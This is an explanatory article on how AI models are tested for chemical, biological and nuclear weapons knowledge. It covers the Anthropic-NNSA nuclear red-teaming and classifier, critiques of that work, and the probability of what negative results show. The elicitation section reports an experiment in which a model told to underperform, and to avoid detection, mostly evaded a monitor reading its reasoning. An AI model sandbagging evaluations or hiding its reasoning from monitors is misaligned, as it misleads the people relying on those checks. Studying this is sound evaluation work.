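# Testing AI models for weapons knowledge they were never trained on: what a negative result can show

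## How are AI models tested for dangerous weapons knowledge?

Companies that build large AI models, and some governments, test those models for knowledge that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The developer usually does this before release and publishes its findings in a document called a system card. The findings help it decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Sometimes the model shows no dangerous knowledge or ability, which is called a negative result. How reassuring that result is depends on what the model was trained on and how hard the testers tried.

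### How a model comes to know things

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights slightly each time a prediction is off. The model picks up facts as a by-product, because having some chemistry encoded in its weights helps it predict the next line of a chemistry textbook. Its stored knowledge is what it can then state without documents or search tools.

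One example is Claude Mythos 5.1, which the developer Anthropic released in September 2026. The general public gets the same model, with more safeguards, under the name Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data included public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company's web crawler does not enter pages that require a password or sign-in. If information is missing from the training data, the model lacks it too unless it can work it out.

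After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model behaves, but it can also add knowledge. For example, a model fine-tuned on a company's repair manuals can answer some questions about those repairs. Similarly, anyone who has both the weights and the right documents could try to add the knowledge that pretraining left out.

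A model can also use text it never trained on, such as a document the user pastes in or results from a search engine the developer has connected. The model reads this text along with the question. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A model with no stored knowledge of last week's election can still report the winner if it can look up the result, so test results depend a lot on whether search is on. In Anthropic's exercises with human experts, participants generally had web search and research tools, so those scores reflect the model and the internet together, not the model's stored knowledge alone.

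### The main kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports testing Astra, the company's newest model, on 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Astra scored 55.8%, while the 36 virology experts to whom SecureBio gave the test averaged 22.1%. A developer can rerun a set like this on every new model, but correct answers about a failed experiment don't show that the model could help someone rescue it.

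In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for harmful answers and judge its responses. Anthropic had its experts rate Mythos 5.1 from 0 (no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. With so few raters, one person's opinion can change the result substantially.

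Uplift trials measure how much more people can achieve with a model than with the other resources available to them. The natural design is to give one group of participants the model, give another group only those other resources, and compare the results. These trials take a lot of effort, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

Other tests are less controlled. Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, a harmless task that draws on similar skills. Seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar figures for the successor model, which came out in November. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought they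 could not have finished in the time available without it. These figures are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group working without the model, because they rely on participants' guesses about how they would have done without it.

Outsiders mostly have to judge these tests from what the developer chooses to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a reporting standard, STREAM, to see which details of their chemical and biological question sets the companies included.

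### Elicitation

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting, extra fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more.

Refusals are the most obvious obstacle, because a model that has learned to decline dangerous questions will also decline them in a test, and a naive grader will mark each refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI has a set of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about the hands-on know-how behind biological threats. Experts answering by consensus score 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct. The true score is presumably between the two, and OpenAI chose the higher one to be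 cautious.

Another remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic did this for its red-teaming, its uplift trials and part of its question sets. This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions much.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong. The experiment is evidence that Astra can underperform when told to, but it doesn't show whether Astra would do so unprompted.

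### Capability thresholds

Testers compare their findings with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. Google calls this a "Critical Capability Level". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need for one of them.

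Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

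Both definitions concern what people could do with the model's help, which no question set measures directly. Developers choose a worrying score for each test, often that of a good human expert, and then weigh the results together, which leaves plenty of room for judgment. Mythos 5.1 passed the scores Anthropic had set on two long virology tasks and a set of virology questions with images. It did not reach even the lower level of concern on a fourth test, about designing DNA that slips past the screening done by gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes CB-1, and applies the safeguards as if it does. The company decided that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards in detail, agrees with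 the same decision for the successor model but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold.

### Three reasons why a model may lack the material

If a model fails a set of questions about weapons and the testers are satisfied that it was trying, it may lack the knowledge needed to answer. This can happen in three ways, which produce similar scores.

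A model may fail a weapons-knowledge test because the material was secret and never on the public internet. A crawler that stops at sign-in pages does not collect classified reports, so the model would not have learned their contents in pretraining. Web search would not find them either. Testers could have predicted this failure before the test began, so they learn very little from it about whether their questions would detect the knowledge in a model that had it. It is less clear whether the model could work out some of the secret material by reasoning from public science.

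A model may also lack the knowledge because the developer removed public material from the training data before training, which is called data filtering. The material is still public, so the model may fail every question with search switched off and answer them with search switched on. A negative result without search is still useful for checking the filter, but it is a poor guide to what a user with an internet connection could get out of the model.

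The remaining possibility is that the model learned the material and the developer later suppressed it, either by training the model to refuse or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to make the model forget. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and someone may be able to recover it by finding the right prompt or fine-tuning the model a little. After a negative result, testers therefore have reason to question their elicitation methods before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

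Testers may therefore need to respond to the same wrong answers by giving the model a search tool, doing more elicitation, or asking a different question. One model can have gaps that call for each of these responses, and an outsider will often struggle to tell them apart. For example, in its account of the training data for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic includes deduplication and classification among its filtering methods but does not list the subjects the filters removed.

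### Why nuclear testing is unusual

Many biologists outside government can write hard questions and know the answers. Virologists could write the SecureBio questions, check one another's work and take the test themselves. But much of the information about nuclear weapons design is secret, US law restricts who may hold it, and an AI company's staff may not be allowed to see it.

This makes it harder both to write the questions and to grade the answers. To write a good question, a tester has to know which details matter and which are already in physics textbooks. The grader has to know the right answer, because a model can write fluently and confidently about weapons physics and still be wrong. A grader without access to the actual weapons information may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a correct one.

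In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, held workshops with nuclear experts on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants. It chose these less secret topics partly because its experts had warned at the outset that progress is hard without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. Even for these topics, the Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that without realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities, developers will find it hard to understand the paths to harm, design effective tests and set meaningful thresholds. The difficulty is presumably worse for weapons design. The experts also said that knowledge that is harmful in itself is easier to identify in biology and chemistry. They thought a would-be nuclear attacker mainly lacks nuclear material, and only secondarily knowledge.

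Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card for Mythos 5.1 in-house, with outside help on chemistry and biology. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop the long virology tasks, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied an RNA sequence design challenge, with 57 human participants for comparison. Even with this help, Anthropic could organise the tests itself and publish the scores. The card has sections on chemical and biological risks, autonomy and cyberattacks, but none on nuclear weapons. The contents list of Anthropic's card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a heading for all four CBRN risks. OpenAI assessed Astra for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, with no nuclear category, while Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes nuclear information among the risks that the company's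 framework covers.

A model may have been tested for nuclear weapons knowledge even if its card has no nuclear section. Anthropic considers such information too sensitive for a private company to assess the risk easily on its own, and has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, to test its models.

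## What did the nuclear tests of Claude involve, and what was the objection?

In 2024 Anthropic and the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing the Claude models for nuclear weapons knowledge. They have disclosed a fair amount about how they worked together but almost nothing about what they found. In October 2025 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that such tests reveal little if the model never learned anything sensitive.

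### Red-teaming in a top-secret cloud

Anthropic says its formal partnership with the NNSA began in February 2024. Testing began in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which first reported the tests that November. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking for ways someone could misuse the model, for example to help develop a weapon. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and the NNSA later tested newer models.

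An expert can give away a secret by asking a model about a particular detail, because the question shows that the detail matters. If the model answers correctly, the transcript may also contain information that no company employee is allowed to read. The NNSA therefore worked with a copy of Claude in a top-secret cloud run by Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before.

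This avoided the problem of grading, because the people who judged Claude's answers could know the right ones. But it also kept most of the evidence from Anthropic. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company says that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and that the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic may not know which questions the testers asked, or how close Claude came to a useful answer.

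### The classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations started building a safeguard. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic told WIRED that the list is controlled but not classified (Gault, 2025, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*). Anthropic's engineers and other AI companies could therefore read it.

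Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The classifier was already running on a share of Claude's traffic when the company announced it in August 2025.

Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 others (the figure is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the prompts' correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

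Anthropic reports that in this testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out that it passed the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign.

These percentages are enough to estimate the makeup of the test set. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of the whole set, which means about 73% of the set was harmful. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would be harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Wrongly flagging none of 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such prompts would still get that result about one time in twelve.

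Small error rates matter here because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear physics wants to build a bomb. Suppose that one in every thousand conversations on nuclear subjects is harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

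The classifier did raise false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was switched on. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic, so it is hard to say how the classifier's performance there compares with the 96.2%.

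The score on harmful prompts may overstate how well the classifier works. Anthropic describes its invented prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while someone who wanted a weapon would probably disguise the question. The company also doesn't make clear whether the published figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier.

More importantly for the dispute, all of these figures measure the classifier, not what Claude knows. The classifier's job is to recognise dangerous questions, and it could score 94.8% whether the model behind it knew a great deal about warheads or nothing about them.

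### What nobody outside knows

Anthropic has never disclosed whether the red-teaming found anything. When the pilot became public in 2024, the company withheld the findings as too sensitive, though it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations for their own testing. The Opus 4.6 card confirms that the general policy is not to publish results. Anthropic's public accounts also leave out the prompts, how many there were, how the NNSA scored the answers, and whether the agency's staff had a helpful-only version of Claude or one that would refuse.

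Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. If the NNSA announced that Claude had answered a certain question correctly, it would tell every reader which of Claude's answers to believe. It is less obvious why the agency couldn't publish how many hours its staff spent or what kind of model they tested. Without such details, an outsider can't tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough or brief.

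Later news of the programme is mostly political. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) reported in March 2026 that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. This put at risk both the nuclear testing and a wider scientific partnership between Anthropic and the department, with planned work that could reach all 17 national laboratories.

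Some cooperation with the government continued. By June, US agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Trump had also signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. In July, Constantin's *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological misuse.

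It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic's main weapons threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company relied on partners to assess the nuclear part. By September, when Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1, the equivalent thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. The company may have moved nuclear testing elsewhere, judged the risk to be lower, or lost its tester.

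### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, made her case to WIRED two months after the classifier was released. According to a summary on the AI Now Institute's site, a model like Claude is only as good as its training data, and the classifier is moot if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. In the article, she makes three separate claims, and a reader could accept one and reject another.

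She first argues that if the NNSA red-teamed a model that was not trained on sensitive nuclear documents, a negative result probably means the model lacked the data, and doesn't show that the NNSA's prompts were comprehensive. She then argues that a classifier built on this inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge is inadequate, and far from what nuclear law and engineering mean by safeguarding. Finally, she objects that the effort rests on the assumption that Claude will develop "emergent nuclear capabilities without further training", which in her view the science does not support.

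Anthropic replied in WIRED that much of its safety work is building safeguards ahead of future risks, and that the classifier is an example. WIRED also quoted Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. He could imagine a model helping someone by combining information from many scattered public papers, but he wanted companies like Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk worries them.

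### Were the prompts comprehensive?

Khlaaf's claim about the prompts is conditional, and outsiders can't check whether the condition holds because Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. The data are very unlikely to include classified weapons reports, but "sensitive" covers more than "classified". Old government reports, academic papers and leaked documents are on the public internet, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them were used to train Claude.

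Khlaaf's objection also assumes, without saying so, that the result was negative. This is a natural guess, since Anthropic kept releasing models, but a company can also release a model after a worrying result if it adds safeguards. If NNSA staff got something dangerous out of Claude, at least some of their prompts worked, and the argument that a negative result is uninformative would not apply.

If both conditions hold, the logic seems right to me as far as it goes, because searching for something that isn't there can't show how good the searcher is.

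How much a negative result should change anyone's mind is a matter of probability, but the result's value also depends on what Anthropic wanted to find out. If it wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safe to release, the model's lack of knowledge is good news, whatever the reason. If it wanted a test that would detect weapons knowledge in a later, better-informed model, Anthropic learned very little from the same result.

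The objection matters because Anthropic relies on negative results. In the Opus 4.6 card, it describes most of its evaluations as "rule-out" tests and says that when a model misses the performance target on one, it can "confidently determine" that the model doesn't yet have the worrying ability. That confidence is justified only if the test can detect the ability. In virology, Anthropic can point to models that score well on the same questions, but it has published no example of a model that showed dangerous knowledge on the nuclear tests.

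Neither reply in WIRED addresses this claim. Anthropic's point about future risks gives a reason to test early, but no reason to think the prompts were good. Stephenson's point helps a little, though indirectly. If a model can assemble something dangerous from public papers, the lack of secrets in Claude's training data did not guarantee a negative result, and a negative result would be some evidence about whether Claude can do this. It still wouldn't show that the NNSA had asked about everything that matters.

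### Is the classifier inadequate?

The classifier probably wasn't based mainly on the red-teaming, so the claim about the classifier doesn't necessarily follow from the claim about the prompts. The NNSA looks after the country's warheads, and its specialists know which subjects a weapons developer would need to ask about. They could have written a useful list of indicators without using a chatbot.

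Accounts differ on how much the tests contributed to the list. Axios reported that the NNSA developed it during the year of red-teaming. Anthropic writes more loosely that the red-teaming "informed" the indicators, and credits the partnership's success to the government's knowledge of the field. On either account, the NNSA brought expertise well beyond the "common nuclear knowledge" Khlaaf had in mind.

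A year of red-teaming Claude could still have taught the testers things that their expertise alone would not, namely how a harmless conversation drifts towards a harmful one and what a dangerous answer from a model looks like. But if Claude knew too little to give dangerous answers, they would have seen few of them. Khlaaf's objection therefore has some force against the classifier, but it applies only to the red-teaming, which was one of the things that went into it.

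A better argument for her conclusion doesn't depend on what Claude knew. The NNSA had to write a list that it could share with a private company, so it presumably had to leave out any topic whose name alone would reveal a secret. The classifier may miss questions about those topics. The published scores would not show this gap, because Anthropic generated its test prompts from the NNSA's examples, and a topic missing from both the list and the examples would be missing from the test too.

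It goes too far to call the classifier moot, even if Claude knows no secrets. Pasted documents and web searches can still supply what its training left out. The classifier can also identify people trying to build a weapon, which is useful even when the model can't help them. Anthropic's reply is strongest here, since it makes sense to have a filter in place before a model needs one. That supports having a classifier, but doesn't show that this one is good enough.

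### Does the work depend on emergence?

Khlaaf's remaining claim is that Anthropic's work makes sense only if the company assumes that models can have emergent capabilities, by which she means abilities that no training document taught and that appear without further training. She thinks there is no good evidence for such capabilities in the nuclear case.

Anthropic could justify the work without that assumption. Its reply concerned future models, and each new Claude is trained separately, on newer and often larger collections of text. A later model could contain more weapons knowledge simply because it was trained on more text. The reply therefore weakens the charge that Anthropic expects abilities to appear "without further training", but it doesn't explain where the new knowledge would come from if the important documents stay secret.

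Stephenson's suggestion comes closer to answering that. In his example, every piece of information is already in some public paper, and the model finds the pieces and fits them together. This is a more modest ability than producing weapons knowledge from nothing. Stephenson could imagine a model doing this, but he offered no case of it and did not think the models of the time were very worrying. Experiments on whether models can piece together facts that no single document states are a better guide than intuition.

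His request for a clearer risk model in effect supports Khlaaf. Anthropic could be worried about a student with no training, a state programme with its own physicists, or a model that leaks something it should never have read. A negative result or a good classifier would mean something different in each case. Until Anthropic specifies the danger, its critics have to guess at the assumption behind the work, and Khlaaf may have guessed wrong.

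### The earlier argument about military AI

Khlaaf had been making a broader version of this argument for a year. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the policy debate has focused on hypothetical CBRN weapons and neglected how armed forces already use AI, especially for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Its examples include Gospel and Lavender, systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. These are not large general-purpose models like Claude, but the paper treats them as a precedent because defence contractors have begun to offer general-purpose models for similar work.

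The paper helps to explain why Khlaaf puts so much weight on training data. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that an AI system's training data is what makes it special, and that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside that data. They call it an unproven hypothesis that more computing power brings unforeseen abilities. On this view, the natural way to find out whether a model is dangerous is to examine its training data, and the natural way to make it safer is to keep sensitive data out. They also expect determined users to get past guardrails, which would be a further reason to doubt a classifier.

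Yet the same paper warns that "emergent military capabilities" may arise from data already inside commercial models. It is referring to personal information collected to sell advertising, which an army could use to find people. This could happen without any training document that teaches the model to pick targets. Stephenson described something similar, with public physics papers in place of personal data. If the two cases are alike, the disagreement over nuclear weapons is more about whether the public nuclear literature contains enough to work with than whether new uses can arise from old data.

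The complaint about priorities has gained some support since 2024. In September 2026, *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) covered a report in which Anthropic described hostile groups misusing its models despite the safeguards. These were real cases of the military misuse that *Mind the Gap* had called neglected, but nobody has published a case of Claude helping to build a nuclear weapon.

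It is harder to show that work on CBRN risks caused the neglect. Anthropic broke with the Trump administration in 2026 over military uses of Claude. Salem reported that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use the model for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. At least in this company's case, years of work on nuclear risk did not prevent it from taking up military uses. Khlaaf and Myers West have also questioned who gets to set the thresholds for acceptable risk, and that objection would apply even if the NNSA's prompts were excellent.

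## What does it mean when a test finds nothing?

Basic probability explains how a negative result can leave little doubt about whether a model has a dangerous ability, yet provide almost no evidence about whether the test would have detected that ability.

### Does the model have the ability?

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the probability that the test detects the ability when the model has it. Assume for now that a model without the ability never tests positive.

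An able model slips through with probability 1 − s, so able models that slip through make up p(1 − s) of all cases. Models without the ability make up the other 1 − p, and they always test negative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the able models that slip through by everything that tests negative:

P(able | negative) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p))

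Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 20% chance of having the capability being tested. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have it and 800 would not. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would miss 20 of the 200. If the other 800 all tested negative, 20 of the 820 negative results (2.4%) would be wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the test would miss 140, and 14.9% of the 940 negative results would be wrong. A negative result would therefore lower the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 2.4% with the first test, but only to 14.9% with the second.

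Now suppose the developer is confident that the training data contained none of the relevant material, and so puts the chance that the model is capable at 1%. A negative result lowers that chance to 0.1% with the good test and 0.7% with the poor one. The model is very probably incapable in either case, but the main reason to think so is the missing data, since the test result lowers the chance by less than one percentage point.

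Kaur (2026), a researcher at the security company APIsec, uses a more general version of this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. After each negative result, Kaur multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), where q1 is how often the procedure gets a hit from a dangerous model and q0 is how often it gets one from an acceptable model. The calculation above set q0 to zero. In a weapons test it could be higher, since a grader may mistake a fluent wrong answer for a correct one. If one unable model in ten tested positive, the 2.4% would only rise to 2.7%. But if the procedure gets hits from 90% of both kinds of model, a negative result doesn't change the odds.

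Repeating a poor test can help in principle. Seven independent runs with a sensitivity of 0.3 would together miss an able model only 8% of the time, compared with 10% for one run with a sensitivity of 0.9. But independent runs are hard to arrange. If the testers failed because none of them knew which detail to ask about, they will probably fail again. Kaur counts 100 questions from one expert, each adapted to the previous answers, as a single trial. Another trial would require a different person to start from scratch. By this count, a year of red-teaming by one agency's staff could amount to only a handful of trials.

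How good the test needs to be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Under Kaur's decision rule, the developer should release only if the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. If the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, the test needs a sensitivity of at least 0.96 to reach those odds. If the chance was 1%, the odds were already 1 to 99, so even the poor test is good enough.

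Because so much depends on p, the developer should explain how it chose the value. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet been observed, recommends using all available information to set the starting probability, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For a nuclear test, the developer would have to describe what it knows about the training data and what it assumes about the model's reasoning. The 1% figure assumes both that the documents are missing and that the model almost certainly can't work out what they contain. If someone thought there was a 10% chance that it could, a negative result would lower that to 1.1% with the good test and 7.2% with the poor one, so the quality of the prompts would matter again. Some of the disagreement between Khlaaf and Anthropic may be about the size of p.

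### Is the test any good?

Suppose the evaluator thinks the prompts are equally likely to be comprehensive, with a sensitivity of 0.9, or narrow, with a sensitivity of 0.3. If the model has a 1% chance of having the capability, a comprehensive test comes back negative 99.1% of the time and a narrow one 99.7% of the time. Because these rates are so close, a negative result only lowers the probability that the test is comprehensive from 50% to 49.8%.

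If there is a 90% chance that the model is capable, the comprehensive test would come back negative 19% of the time and the narrow one 73% of the time. In that case, a negative result lowers the probability that the test is comprehensive to 20.7%. The evaluator expected a positive result, so a negative one is a good reason to suspect that the prompts were too narrow.

| Chance the model is able, before the test | Chance it is able after a negative result, if the test is comprehensive | Chance it is able after a negative result, if the test is narrow | Chance the test is comprehensive after a negative result |
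|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 49.8% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 14.9% | 46.6% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 86.3% | 20.7% |

The last column never rises above its starting value of 50%, whatever the value of p. A narrow test misses more, so it is always at least as likely as a comprehensive one to give a negative result. More negative results don't raise the probability either. If ten different models each have a 1% chance of being able and all ten test negative, the probability that the test is comprehensive is still 48.5%. Probably none of the ten models was able, so the test had little chance to miss one that was.

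Khlaaf's first claim is therefore sound on this point. She could have gone further, because even if the model had been trained on the data, a negative result wouldn't show that the prompts were comprehensive.

But a negative result can still be correct. If the model had a 1% chance of being capable before the test, it is at least 99.3% likely to be incapable after a negative result, whichever test the evaluator used.

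The developer may mistakenly credit the test for a low risk that was due to the missing data, and then rely on the test after the data have changed. Suppose leaked documents enter a later model's training data unnoticed, and the true chance that the model is capable rises to 90%. The narrow test comes back negative again. The developer, still starting from 1%, concludes that the risk is 0.7%, when it is actually 86.3%.

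### Positive controls

The usual way to check a test is to try it on a case that should come out positive, called a positive control. In the example above, the evaluator would run the prompts on a model that definitely has the ability. A hit would raise the probability that the test is comprehensive from 50% to 75%, and a miss would lower it to 12.5%. Hits on three such models, if independent, would raise it to 96.4%. The evaluator would learn far more about the test from even one such run than from the ten clean results.

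Drug regulators have long faced the same problem. If patients on a new drug do no better than patients on a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it does. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

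One remedy is to add a third group of patients, who take a drug already known to work. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug probably doesn't work. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug. This can happen even in well-controlled trials. The FDA lists depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions for which effective drugs do not reliably beat a placebo.

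A weapons-knowledge test is most like a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a certain side effect. If the side effect is equally common in the drug and placebo groups, that is reassuring only if the trial would have detected a difference. The FDA therefore advises that such a trial ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect. Sometimes researchers can rely instead on earlier trials that detected the side effect, but only if the new trial closely follows the same design and is run to a high standard. By analogy, AI testers could cite past cases in which the same procedure detected weapons knowledge in a model that had it, but not cases in which the procedure found nothing.

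The guideline also warns about incentives. A company trying to show that its drug works has a strong reason to run the trial carefully, because most mistakes make a real difference harder to see. A company hoping to find no difference has less reason to prevent those mistakes, because they help produce the result it wants. AI developers are in the same position when they test a model they want to release. Weak prompts and short sessions make a negative result more likely, even if everyone involved is honest.

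Some software testers already enforce positive controls strictly. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, tests whether a program stops a model from reading a file outside its permitted folder. The program passes if the file's contents never reach the model. But it would also pass if the file were unreadable for some unrelated reason, so the benchmark opens the same file by another route to check that it is readable. If a control like this fails, the benchmark marks every test that depends on it as failed, because a pass "can only be vacuous".

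Kaur is nearly as strict about AI red-teaming, arguing that without a hit rate measured on a positive control, a negative result "cannot be weighed at all". Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the rate. The demand seems right for judging the test, but too strong for judging the model. If the chance that the model had the knowledge was 1% before the test, a negative result leaves it somewhere between zero and 1%, however bad the prompts were. Without a control, nobody can work out how much the test lowered that chance.

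A control can also make a test look better than it is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place models on a single scale of danger and allow the test's sensitivity to vary along it. If the sensitivity rate is a constant r, the probability of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd), where d is how far past the threshold the model is. With r set at 0.5 for illustration, testers would detect this 39% of the time for a model one unit past the threshold and 86% of the time for a model four units past it. A test that easily detects an expert-level control could therefore miss a model that has only just become dangerous, which is the kind of model a capability threshold is meant to identify.

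### The rule of three

Testers who have no control may want to rely on the number of prompts instead. The rule of three seems to justify this. If an event never happens in n independent random trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. For 100 trials, this is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, 100 trials would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time.

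Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when a report claims no complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

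Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to 100 questions. If the testers had drawn the questions at random from everything that would-be weapon makers ask, they could put an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of dangerous answers. At that rate, someone who asked 100 such questions would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Larger test sets can also miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that if one prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful answer, 520 random prompts would still produce no harmful answers 59% of the time.

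Testers can't draw their weapons questions this way, because nobody has a list of everything a would-be weapon maker might ask. Experts choose prompts they consider revealing, or write a few and generate variations. The rule then covers, at best, further prompts of the same kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, but even the wider figure covers only similar questions. Kaur points out that, without some argument that the test prompts resemble real ones, a clean test sets no upper limit on the rate of harm in actual use. All the dangerous answers could lie in a topic the testers never raised.

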